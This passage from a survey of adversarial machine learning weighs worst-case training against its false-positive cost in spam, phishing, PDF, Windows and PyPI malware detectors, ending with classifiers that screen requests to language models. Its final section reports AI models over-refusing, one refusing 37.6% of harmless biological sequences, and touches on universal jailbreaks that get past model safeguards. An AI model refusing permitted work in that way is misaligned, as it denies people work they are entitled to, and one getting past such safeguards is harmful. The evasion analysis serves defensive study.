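Naveiro and colleagues tested a spammer with mistaken beliefs, who chose the best change according to a wrong estimate of the chance of being flagged. They compared their risk-analysis filter with one whose owner was certain of the spammer's belief. The two filters did about equally well when the belief was close to what the owner assumed, though allowing for too much uncertainty made the risk-analysis filter worse. The risk-analysis filter did better when the belief was far off. Its accuracy stayed above 0.89 when the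 spammer's errors followed the type of distribution the filter was built for, and above 0.87 when they followed a different one.

This evidence about imperfect best responses is limited. The simulated spammer still maximised something, unlike the spammer who gets past Dalvi and colleagues' filter by never disguising anything. Naveiro and colleagues leave random attacks and multiple attackers for later work. They also report only accuracy for the mistaken spammer, so the effect on false positives is unknown.

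### Training against a set of possible motives

A designer who can't put probabilities on motives may still be able to rule some out. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes a motive using a utility matrix, which has a row for each true label and a column for each label the classifier might give. An entry is 1 if the attacker gains from that result and 0 if not. For example, an employee who tries to fool a face-recognition lock gains only from being taken for someone with higher clearance.

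The designer collects all the plausible matrices in an incentive uncertainty set, U, and trains the classifier f to minimise

the largest value, over all u in U, of the average loss on f(x + δ_u),

where δ_u is the permitted change that gives an attacker with matrix u the most utility. Ehrenberg and colleagues call this strategic training.

The largest possible set contains every matrix with entries between 0 and 1, including one with a 1 for every wrong label and a 0 for every correct one. An attacker with this matrix accepts any error that the permitted changes can produce, so no other attacker with the same changes can cause more errors. Training against the largest set is therefore the same as training against this attacker alone. This is ordinary adversarial training, the neural-network counterpart of a minimax classifier. At the other extreme, a set containing only a matrix of zeros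 gives ordinary training, because no attacker has a reason to attack.

The method is less useful for spam filtering. Spam can only be mislabelled as "innocuous", and a spammer gains nothing from getting ordinary mail blocked. The AD-SVM already assumes both. The remaining uncertainty in a two-class problem is how much the attacker will sacrifice to evade detection, which these matrices don't include.

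### Right and wrong guesses about motives

Ehrenberg and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The attacker could change each image only slightly, within a fixed norm bound. A normally trained ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, was 93.1% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under full attack, in which any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. Adversarial training raised accuracy under full attack to 45.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 79.8%.

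Most attackers with narrower aims did less damage. Against attackers who wanted one particular wrong label for each class, the adversarially trained network scored 69.9% on average, ranging from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on which labels the attackers wanted.

The next table shows how much the same type of network gains when the designer guesses the attacker's motive correctly, and how much it loses when the attacker wants any error. The first row averages over random one-label attackers. The next two rows use the most damaging attacker in the assumed set.

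| Labels the attacker is assumed to want | Clean images | Assumed attacker | Adversarial training against that attacker | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known wrong label per class | 90.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| Any label in the other category (animal or vehicle) | 85.1% | 73.4% | 67.4% | 33.4% |
| Any wrong label in the same category | 78.9% | 52.5% | 49.6% | 40.7% |
| Any wrong label (adversarial training) | 79.8% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

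These are accuracies, not false-positive rates. None of the ten classes is malicious, so the results don't show how many innocuous items a security classifier would flag.

Guessing correctly about one-label attackers gains 8.0 points over adversarial training, while guessing wrong loses 15.3 points under full attack. If every image is attacked, the guess is therefore worth making only when it has at least about a two-thirds chance of being right. The other two assumptions have smaller gains and losses but similar break-even probabilities, 67% and 62%.

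An attacker who knows which target labels the designer didn't plan for can do more harm. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained VGG, an older type of network, to expect attackers who wanted a label in the other category. It scored 69.8% against those attackers, compared with 56.8% for adversarial training. Against attackers who wanted a label in the same category, it scored 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for adversarial training.

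A designer can hedge by training part of the time against random one-label attackers. In the tests, hedging reduced the gain from guessing the attacker's motives correctly, though some gain remained even with 80% of the weight on random attackers. It also reduced the damage from a wrong guess, but when the true attacker was the worst possible one, a wrong guess still did more damage than adversarial training.

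One result suggests that strategic training can make a classifier depend on the attack it was trained against. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 trained against known one-label attackers scored 76.4% under attack but only 53.9% on clean images. An attack should not help a classifier, so the network may have learned to use it as a clue to the true class: if the attacker always makes dogs look slightly like trucks, a faint trace of a truck suggests a dog. Under full attack, the network scored 8.0%, compared with 21.8% for one trained adversarially.

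### How common attacks have to be

Even a right guess about motives is worth little if hardly anyone attacks. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, let ρ be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, so that

accuracy = (1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × accuracy under attack.

Write Δacc for the clean accuracy that a defence gives up and Δrob for the accuracy under attack that it gains. The defended classifier is better only if

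ρ > Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

In Samsinger and colleagues' main example, adversarial training cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the break-even share was about 17%. In another example it was about 10%. They think the real share may be as low as 1%, in which case the undefended model would be better in both examples, but they cite no measurement.

A wrong guess about motives also looks less serious under the formula. For the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training beats normal training only if attackers alter more than 23% of images. Training against a known one-label attacker beats normal training above about 3% if the guess is right, and above about 8% if the attacker wants any error. Even after that wrong guess, it beats adversarial training until attackers alter about 41% of images, because it loses so little accuracy on clean images.

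Samsinger and colleagues also ask when an attack is worthwhile. A rational attacker attacks if the chance of success exceeds

(cost of the attack + loss if caught) / (gain from success + loss if caught).

With a gain of 4, a loss of 2 and no cost, as in the earlier threshold game, that chance is one third. Samsinger and colleagues argue that attacks usually cost little and seldom lead to punishment, so the required chance is close to zero and a rational attacker always attacks. If so, ρ depends mainly on the share of traffic that attackers control, and a defender may learn more by measuring that share than by refining estimates of the attacker's gain.

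Their formula counts all errors equally, which doesn't suit a spam filter. If a false positive costs c times as much as a missed malicious item, a defence that raises the false-positive rate by ΔF and the detection rate under attack by ΔD is worthwhile only if the malicious share exceeds

c ΔF / (c ΔF + ΔD).

On web spam under the medium attack, the restrained AD-SVM with C_ξ = 0.5 raised the false-positive rate by about 12 percentage points and the detection rate by about 27. The break-even share of malicious pages is about 31% if the two errors are equally harmful, and about 82% if a false positive is ten times as harmful as a missed detection. Both figures are rough because the error rates are estimates, and both assume that every malicious page is disguised.

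In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris reach a similar rule. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones. The robust model is then worth using only if it loses no more accuracy than the ordinary model's accuracy times the share of inputs attacked. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of at most 0.95 points. The adversarially trained networks above lost between 8 and 13 points.

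The acceptable loss is larger if successful attacks are much more harmful than ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent loan whose proceeds go to a country that won't help recover them. In their model, if an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss in the 1% case rises from 0.95 points to about 8.7.

One recommendation is to have people check a random sample of the classifier's decisions, which puts a probable upper limit on the share of items that are attacks. For example, if 300 random items include no attacks, the defender can be about 95% confident that the share is below 1%, provided the reviewers can recognise a disguised item.

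### Whether real attackers optimise

The best direct evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The title refers to the standard research attack, which uses the gradient of a model's output to find the most damaging small change. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a security company's phishing detector, which processed hundreds of thousands of web pages in July 2022 and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these cases to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion.

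The phishers used simple tactics. They blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped it on 20 and changed the style of the company's name on 25. They left out the name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. One page had "Passwrd" in place of "Password". Phishers have used such tricks for decades to confuse software that reads text from images.

The sample includes only pages that left the detector uncertain. A well-optimised attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never reach an analyst. The method is therefore much better at finding clumsy attacks than skilful ones. Any estimate of how common evasion is has the same gap. If the unreviewed uncertain pages were similar to the reviewed ones, about 200 of the uncertain pages were evasive, or around 0.1% of all pages at most. This estimate leaves out every page that fooled the detector completely.

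Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out, for any particular page, that the attacker computed gradients. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 pages, adds that only the attackers could confirm their strategy. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

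*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that intruders can't see a network detector's gradients and have easier options, such as changes that need no knowledge of the model. But it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that nobody has found a real intruder using gradients, so it adds no new observations of attackers.

Attackers who use simple tactics can be acting rationally. A phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo would waste money on anything more elaborate. Apruzzese and colleagues also treat security as a matter of cost for both sides. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common signature, not optimising an attack. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023)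 argues that ordinary software flaws are also easier to exploit than the mathematics of a model. This evidence is more consistent with an attacker who has to pay for effort than with one who always finds the most damaging change.

Measuring that effort is difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant used 608, so the winning attack took less effort by the usual measure, the number of queries. But the winners were two people who finished after 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work. Even so, a defender who estimated effort from queries alone could easily rank these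 attacks in the wrong order.

Real attackers may also have poor information. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of spam defence at Facebook, which look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious activity and forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same post. Even a spammer who wants to optimise will therefore often choose the wrong change, much like the simulated spammer with mistaken beliefs.

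### The case for assuming the worst

The main argument for worst-case training is that none of this evidence guarantees how the next attacker will behave. The lower bound on performance that Cárdenas and Baras describe holds whatever the attacker's aims or mistakes, as long as the attacker's changes stay within the assumed limits. The designer doesn't have to identify the attacker, estimate a payoff or assume that all attackers want the same thing.

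Evidence about motives is also hard to collect and soon goes out of date. Brückner and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate senders' costs even from recent mail. Attackers use simple tricks while simple tricks work, so their behaviour against today's detector is weak evidence of what they would do against a better one. Costs change too. The phishing pages date from July 2022, and by April 2025 language models were writing about half of the spam in the collection that Hao and colleagues studied. An attacker who learns what the defender has assumed can also choose an attack that the assumption doesn't cover, which is how the VGG network's score fell to 23.8%.

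An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random variants of a file and keeps the best one at each step. A defence that only blocks gradient-based attacks, the usual method in research, can therefore give false reassurance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine published defences for image classifiers made gradients hard to use without removing the underlying weakness, and it got around those seven. It argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

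The argument is strongest where a single successful attack does serious damage or where attackers can practise in private. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models when thieves have already stolen the model or its data, or when the owner has to ship the model to users. In one of their cases, people took apart the Cylance antivirus program, found text that it associated with trusted software, and added that text to malware, which the program then let through.

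But the designer still has to set the right limits on what an attacker can change. Deleting a logo, as a phisher might, is a much larger change than the small ones the CIFAR-10 networks were trained to resist. A defender who chose those networks' limits would lose accuracy on unmodified inputs and still have no guarantee against one of the simplest tactics in the phishing sample.

With the three-word filter, an owner who knows nothing about the spammer's gain can flag every message that contains "free", as the owner who has to commit first does. This works even if the spammer makes mistakes or changes nothing, but it flags 10% of innocuous mail, twice as much as when the owner is unsure which of two values the gain has. If spammers can sell the same thing without using the word "free", the filter catches none of their messages.

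## Feasible changes and false alarms in security detectors

A limit on changes to feature values can rule out changes that attackers make easily. A spammer can drop the word "free", for example, and make the same offer in other words. That feature goes from present to absent, the largest change possible, but the spammer loses almost nothing. The limit can also allow changes that no attacker could make, and a classifier trained against those changes may flag more harmless items for no benefit.

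### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish two ways of describing an attack. It can be described in the problem space, which contains actual emails, files and programs, or in the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier computes from them.

The function φ turns an item z into its features, x = φ(z). The AD-SVM's attacker chooses x + δ directly, but a real attacker has to find a working item z′ whose features are close to x + δ, and there may not be one. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a PDF file. Adding an object makes the file larger, so an attacker may be unable to add the object and shrink the file at the same time.

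Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on real changes:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker is able to add, remove or alter.
- **Preserved semantics:** the item must still do its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** the item must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
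- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive any automatic clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

The free-range and restrained bounds represent these constraints only crudely. They also let each feature change independently, while a real change to a program often alters several features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features. AD-SVM training may therefore cover combinations of feature values that no working program has.

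*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, a 2025 study of Windows malware, treats the size of a change as unimportant because malware can look like anything as long as it still works. Tong and colleagues add that even a very small numerical change can break a malicious file.

Pierazzi and colleagues showed that evasion remains practical under the constraints. Using 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they generated realistic disguised apps that got past both a leading malware detector and a version of it hardened against evasion. Each disguised app took a few minutes to generate on average.

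### Swapping one feature for another

Replacing a word with a synonym shows how a distance can overstate the attacker's cost. Lowd and Meek's attacker pays for every feature that differs from the ideal message x:

cost = Σ_i a_i |x′_i − x_i|,

where a_i is the importance of feature i. If each feature records whether a word is present and every a_i is 1, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears.

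Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, published in 2014, give each feature i a class F_i of acceptable substitutes and change the cost to

cost = Σ_i min_j a_i |x′_j − x_i|,

where j ranges over the members of F_i that the spammer has added or removed. Replacing "money" with "cash" now costs nothing, because the new word does the job of the old one. Adding "cash" while keeping "money" still costs 1. A spammer with a fixed budget can therefore afford far more disguises than the first formula implies.

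Substitution also makes removing features risky. Designers often drop words that add little accuracy, partly to prevent overfitting. Suppose "money" and "cash" are both typical of spam, and a designer keeps only "money" because it separates spam from legitimate mail slightly better. The filter does almost as well on past mail, but a spammer who switches to "cash" removes that evidence.

Li and Vorobeychik tested this on Enron emails, Ling-Spam and a set of internet advertisements, using four types of classifier. For Enron, they trained on 3,172 emails and used between 5 and 1,000 words. The lowest error tended to require more words when spammers responded to the filter than when they didn't. Larger classes of substitutes made the attacks more damaging.

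One remedy is to use a single feature for each class of substitutes, such as "any word for money". Filters built this way often beat Brückner and Scheffer's two classifier-first filters on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. Merging words discards information. If innocuous mail often contains "money" but rarely "cash", a filter with the merged feature can't use that difference, which could raise false positives.

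### Optimising against substitution

Li and Vorobeychik's second remedy makes the spammer's reply part of the training problem. The filter's owner chooses the weights w to minimise

α × (hinge losses on innocuous messages) + (1 − α) × (hinge losses on disguised spam) + λ Σ_i |w_i|.

Each spam message appears in the disguise that its sender would choose after probing the filter, or unchanged if every disguise the sender finds would alter the message too much. Raising α makes false positives count for more. The last term pushes weights towards zero and so removes features, but removing too many gives spammers more substitutes, so the optimisation has to balance the two effects.

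The full problem is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It would need a set of constraints for every possible disguise of every spam message. To make it smaller, Li and Vorobeychik group the spam into 100 clusters and treat each as one spammer. They also start with only a few disguises, solve the problem, add the spammers' best replies to the resulting filter, and repeat until no new replies appear.

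The resulting filter had a lower error rate than a standard SVM and both of Brückner and Scheffer's filters on all three collections. This comparison uses total error, not false-positive rates. The simulated spammers had a cost budget of 5 with 5 queries, or 20 with 10 queries. Using 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best error rate, and the filter kept more features as the spammers' query budget grew.

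The method handles only small problems. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, say that it scales to dozens of features, while a simpler method scales to thousands:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Find the best disguise for each malicious item against that classifier.
3. Add any new disguises to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain.
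4. Repeat until no new disguises appear.

They report that this usually takes 5 to 20 rounds. When it stops, the training data include every malicious item's best disguise against the final classifier. The training loss counts all of those, plus earlier disguises whose losses can't be negative, so it is at least as large as the loss under attack. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low loss under attack on the same data. The guarantee fails if the search in step 2 misses a better disguise that a real attacker finds.

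The retraining method adds only malicious examples, which could make the classifier flag more items. A designer who reweights the data to restore the original balance loses the guarantee. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) nevertheless found that retrained classifiers were never significantly worse on unmodified handwritten digits. On Enron emails with 30 features, retraining did nearly as well as the full optimisation. The results on malware have been much less consistent.

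### Malicious PDF files

Tong and colleagues tested whether training in feature space protects a detector against changes to real files. They used an existing attack program that alters malicious PDFs and checks that each one is still harmful. The detectors were SL2013 and Hidost, which use a file's structure, and two versions of PDFRate, which use its content and metadata. The training data contained 5,586 malicious and 4,476 innocuous files.

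The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files that the attack program failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | No defence | Feature-space training | Feature-space training with conserved features | Training on the working attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
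| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Feature-space training fully protected PDFRate but left SL2013 and Hidost exposed. Tong and colleagues closed most or all of that gap by training against an attacker who could change every feature except the conserved ones. Conserved features are those an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. The researchers found 8 among the 6,087 features of SL2013, 7 among the 961 of Hidost and 4 among the 135 of the version of PDFRate with binary features.

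Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a linear SVM to select eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. The features that best separate past files may just reflect attackers' habits, such as leaving the author field empty, which attackers can change freely.

Conserved features alone don't make a usable detector either. A rule that flags every PDF containing JavaScript resists the attack, but it flags 4% of harmless files and misses 14% of malicious ones. At the same false-positive rate, a classifier using all eight conserved features of SL2013 misses 11%. If 1% of files are malicious, about four in five of the classifier's alarms are false.

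Robust training can lower a detector's detection rate at low false-positive rates without much change in the usual summary score, the area under the ROC curve, which averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates. After feature-space training, Hidost still scored above 99% on this measure, but its detection rate fell considerably at false-positive rates below 1%, where a malware scanner would normally operate. Protecting the conserved features reduced this kind of loss for SL2013 and the yes-or-no PDFRate.

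Most of the detectors trained on the working attack stopped nothing when tested against a second attack method, while those trained in feature space with conserved features stopped everything. Tong and colleagues didn't build actual files for the second attack, but it only adds features, which they consider easy to do in practice. Training on a realistic attack can therefore be less effective than training on an abstract one if the detector learns only patterns specific to the realistic attack.

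### What wider limits cost in false positives

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites two earlier attempts at retraining that produced useless detectors. One raised the false-positive rate to as much as 85% on PDFs, and the other to 67% on Android apps. Chen and colleagues argue that training without a proper limit on the attacker's changes raises false positives. The free-range AD-SVM breaks down in a similar way when C_f approaches 1.

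A PDF can be represented as a tree of objects, and their own limit is on how many of the tree's main branches an attacker changes. Changing one branch can affect at most 4 features and changing another can affect 1,195, but each counts as a single change. A limit on the number of features would treat these two changes very differently.

One defense is to train a neural network so that a mathematical check can prove it resists all permitted changes. For each malicious file, the check computes a range containing every list of features that the permitted changes could produce. It then passes this range through the network and tests whether any possible output would be "innocuous". The range includes the features of files that would no longer work, so the proof covers more changes than real attackers can use.

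The table shows how the false-positive rate depends on the changes that training allows for. The last column converts the published rates into numbers of files, using the 2,698 innocuous files in the test set.

| Changes allowed for in training | False-positive rate | Innocuous files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 2 |
| Deletions in one branch, or insertions in one | 0.56% | 15 |
| Deletions in up to two branches | 1.04% | 28 |
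| Insertions in any branch | 1.93% | 52 |
| Insertions in all branches but one | 2.3% | 62 |

The check proved that the model in the second row would still flag 92.27% of malicious test files, on average, across three types of change. The model's accuracy on unmodified files was 99.74%, or about 16 errors in 6,146 files. Of these errors, 15 were false positives, so it missed about one malicious file. The ordinary network missed about four, so the only drawback of robustness in this test was extra false alarms.

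Those few files matter when malware is rare. If 1% of files are malicious, about 93% of the ordinary network's alarms are true, compared with 64% for the second model and 30% for the last. The order of the last two rows is surprising, because insertions in any branch include everything the last model allows for. False positives don't rise steadily as the limits widen, and they didn't for the AD-SVM either.

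Retraining on examples within the same limits, without a proof, kept false positives between 0.07% and 0.15%. The limits therefore seem to matter more than retraining for avoiding rates like 85%. Attackers who ignored the limits could still get past the second model, but the search took more work. An attack designed with the defence in mind needed up to 3.7 times as many changes as against the other models, and an attack designed without considering the defence needed up to 21 times as many.

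### Detectors that additions can't fool

If attackers can add features but not remove them, a designer can make additions useless. In the AD-SVM's notation, d_ij is then zero and an item's score can fall by at most

t_i = Σ_j max(−w_j, 0) r_ij.

If none of a classifier's weights are negative, adding features never makes an item look less malicious. Such a classifier is called monotonic, and its designer doesn't have to estimate how many features an attacker will add.

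A monotonic classifier, however, cannot treat the presence of any feature as evidence that an input is benign. In the three-word spam example, a monotonic filter has to ignore "meeting" and "thanks", so it flags every message containing "free" and has a false-positive rate of 10%.

Chen and colleagues trained monotonic classifiers on their PDF data, with an average accuracy of 99% and false-positive rates under 2%. They note that an earlier monotonic detector caught only 62% of malware in a much harder test, which used more than 1.1 million programs and held back the newer ones for testing. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* extends the idea with a preprocessing step before the monotonic function. One version uses example attacks to learn which features attackers can change, so its protection depends on how well those examples represent future attacks.

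### Windows programs at a fixed false-positive rate

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) compared detectors at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They set the thresholds using harmless files from Windows installations and common applications. The malware dates from March to December 2024. Each month, they updated the detector with 500 recent labelled files and tested it on the next month's malware.

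The attacker could make only changes that kept a program working and increased its size by at most 5%. The attacker could see the detector's score but not how the detector worked. The table gives averages over five months and the three false-positive rates.

| Disguised malware used in training | Attacks that succeed | Detection of undisguised malware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | Baseline |
| Recent malware only | 5% | At most 4 points lower |
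| Recent and older malware | 3% | 32 to 44 points lower |

The last detector is worse than the second even if every attacker uses a disguise. Malware that a detector misses in its original form doesn't need a disguise, so the lost detection far outweighs the 2-point gain. The success rates don't reflect this because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors had already caught. That makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it selects malware that is easy to detect, and at the 0.5% rate one month had only 54 such samples.

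The choice of model mattered more than retraining. When Li and colleagues ran the same attack on a different detector, which reads a program's raw bytes, at a false-positive rate of 1%, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. They suggest that their own detector, which converts each program into an image, is less sensitive to small local changes.

They also tested an attacker who could make small changes to every feature, whether or not a working program could have the resulting values. This attacker always beat the undefended detector and both detectors trained on disguised programs. Training against small feature changes greatly reduced that attacker's success but gave no consistent protection against changes to real programs. Tong and colleagues had found that protection against feature changes carried over better to working PDFs, so designers have to test whether it does for each detector.

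### Python packages in daily use

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, studied malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Their attacker could rewrite a package's code in several ways that left its function unchanged, and chose the rewrites that most reduced the detector's score. The dataset contained 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless packages. The detection rates below are at a false-positive rate of 1%.

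| Detector | Original packages | Rewritten packages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (GuardDog) | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| Boosted trees | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| Boosted trees trained on rewritten packages | 95.64% | 86.81% |

Robust training seems to have almost no downside in this test, but the attack used the same kinds of rewriting as the training. Montaruli and colleagues then ran the last two detectors on 122,398 package releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days, 354 of them malicious. The robust detector, which had led by more than 62 points in the laboratory, caught 246 of the malicious releases, and the ordinary one caught 242. Each raised 1,210 false alarms.

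Most of the malicious packages that the detectors found didn't use these disguises. The robust detector caught six more packages that used them and two fewer that didn't. Its training data included a fifth of the available rewritten packages. Including all of them cut the number of malicious packages caught to 146, with about as many false alarms.

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one alarm in six was true. PyPI had introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of its false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues therefore also tested a rate of 0.1% on another 91,949 releases, collected over 37 days, after adding data from the first trial to the training set. The detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, or about 92 of the 216 malicious releases and 81 false alarms in total. At 1%, it had caught 180 with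 781 false alarms. Lowering the rate thus reduced false alarms by about nine tenths and detections by about half.

A company that checks only the packages it uses can accept a higher false-positive rate. Montaruli and colleagues set the threshold for a 10% rate and monitored 1,596 packages at a large software company for 37 days. They recorded 1.24 false alarms a day, or about 46 in total. If each package counts once, the rate was about 3%, so a threshold set on one collection of packages can produce a very different false-positive rate on another.

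### Network traffic with a cap on the damage

*Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) describes a network that gives priority to traffic from AI agents and has to detect other traffic imitating it. In a test of 352 flows, 86 of which were imitations, the classifier rejected 55 of the imitations (64%) and 2.6% of the genuine flows. These figures are of little use for comparing the classifier with the malware detectors, because the designers didn't fix the false-positive rate in advance and their attackers imitated a traffic pattern instead of preserving a program's function.

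Besides using the classifier, the network caps the rate of priority traffic, which limits what an undetected impostor can gain. Such a cap lets a designer tolerate more missed attacks and keep the false-positive rate low.

### Requests to language models

Classifiers that screen requests to language models face attackers who can write any text. A harmful request must still obtain a harmful answer, just as modified malware must still work, but there are so many ways to ask that a limit on feature values would be hard to justify. False positives here are harmless requests that are refused.

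*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that the AI company Anthropic developed to guard against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful questions. The study found that the classifiers made the model significantly more robust without refusing a significant amount of user traffic. However, while they wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they wrongly flagged 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set written by experts.

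An average over all users can hide a rate like this. If one request in 1,000 were a chemistry question as hard as those in GPQA, flagging 26% of them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but a working chemist might get a refusal every day. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. A developer can therefore reduce wrongful refusals, at least to some extent, by using a larger classifier, which requires more computing.

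Language models also refuse requests on their own, without a separate classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three of Anthropic's models to screen biological sequences, some of which were toxins, and recorded how often each model refused the task.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

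Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, but the difference in toxins refused is within the margin of error. These rates come from a specialist task, and ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals.

The study also found that counting refusals as alarms, instead of excluding them, changed the measured detection rate by a factor of about ten. A refusal may reflect a general policy on the subject rather than a judgement about the particular sequence.

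If refusals do count as alarms, rare hazards create the same problem as rare malware. If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, only about 1 in 87 refusals by Opus 4.8 would involve a toxin, and about 1 in 455 refusals by Sonnet 5.
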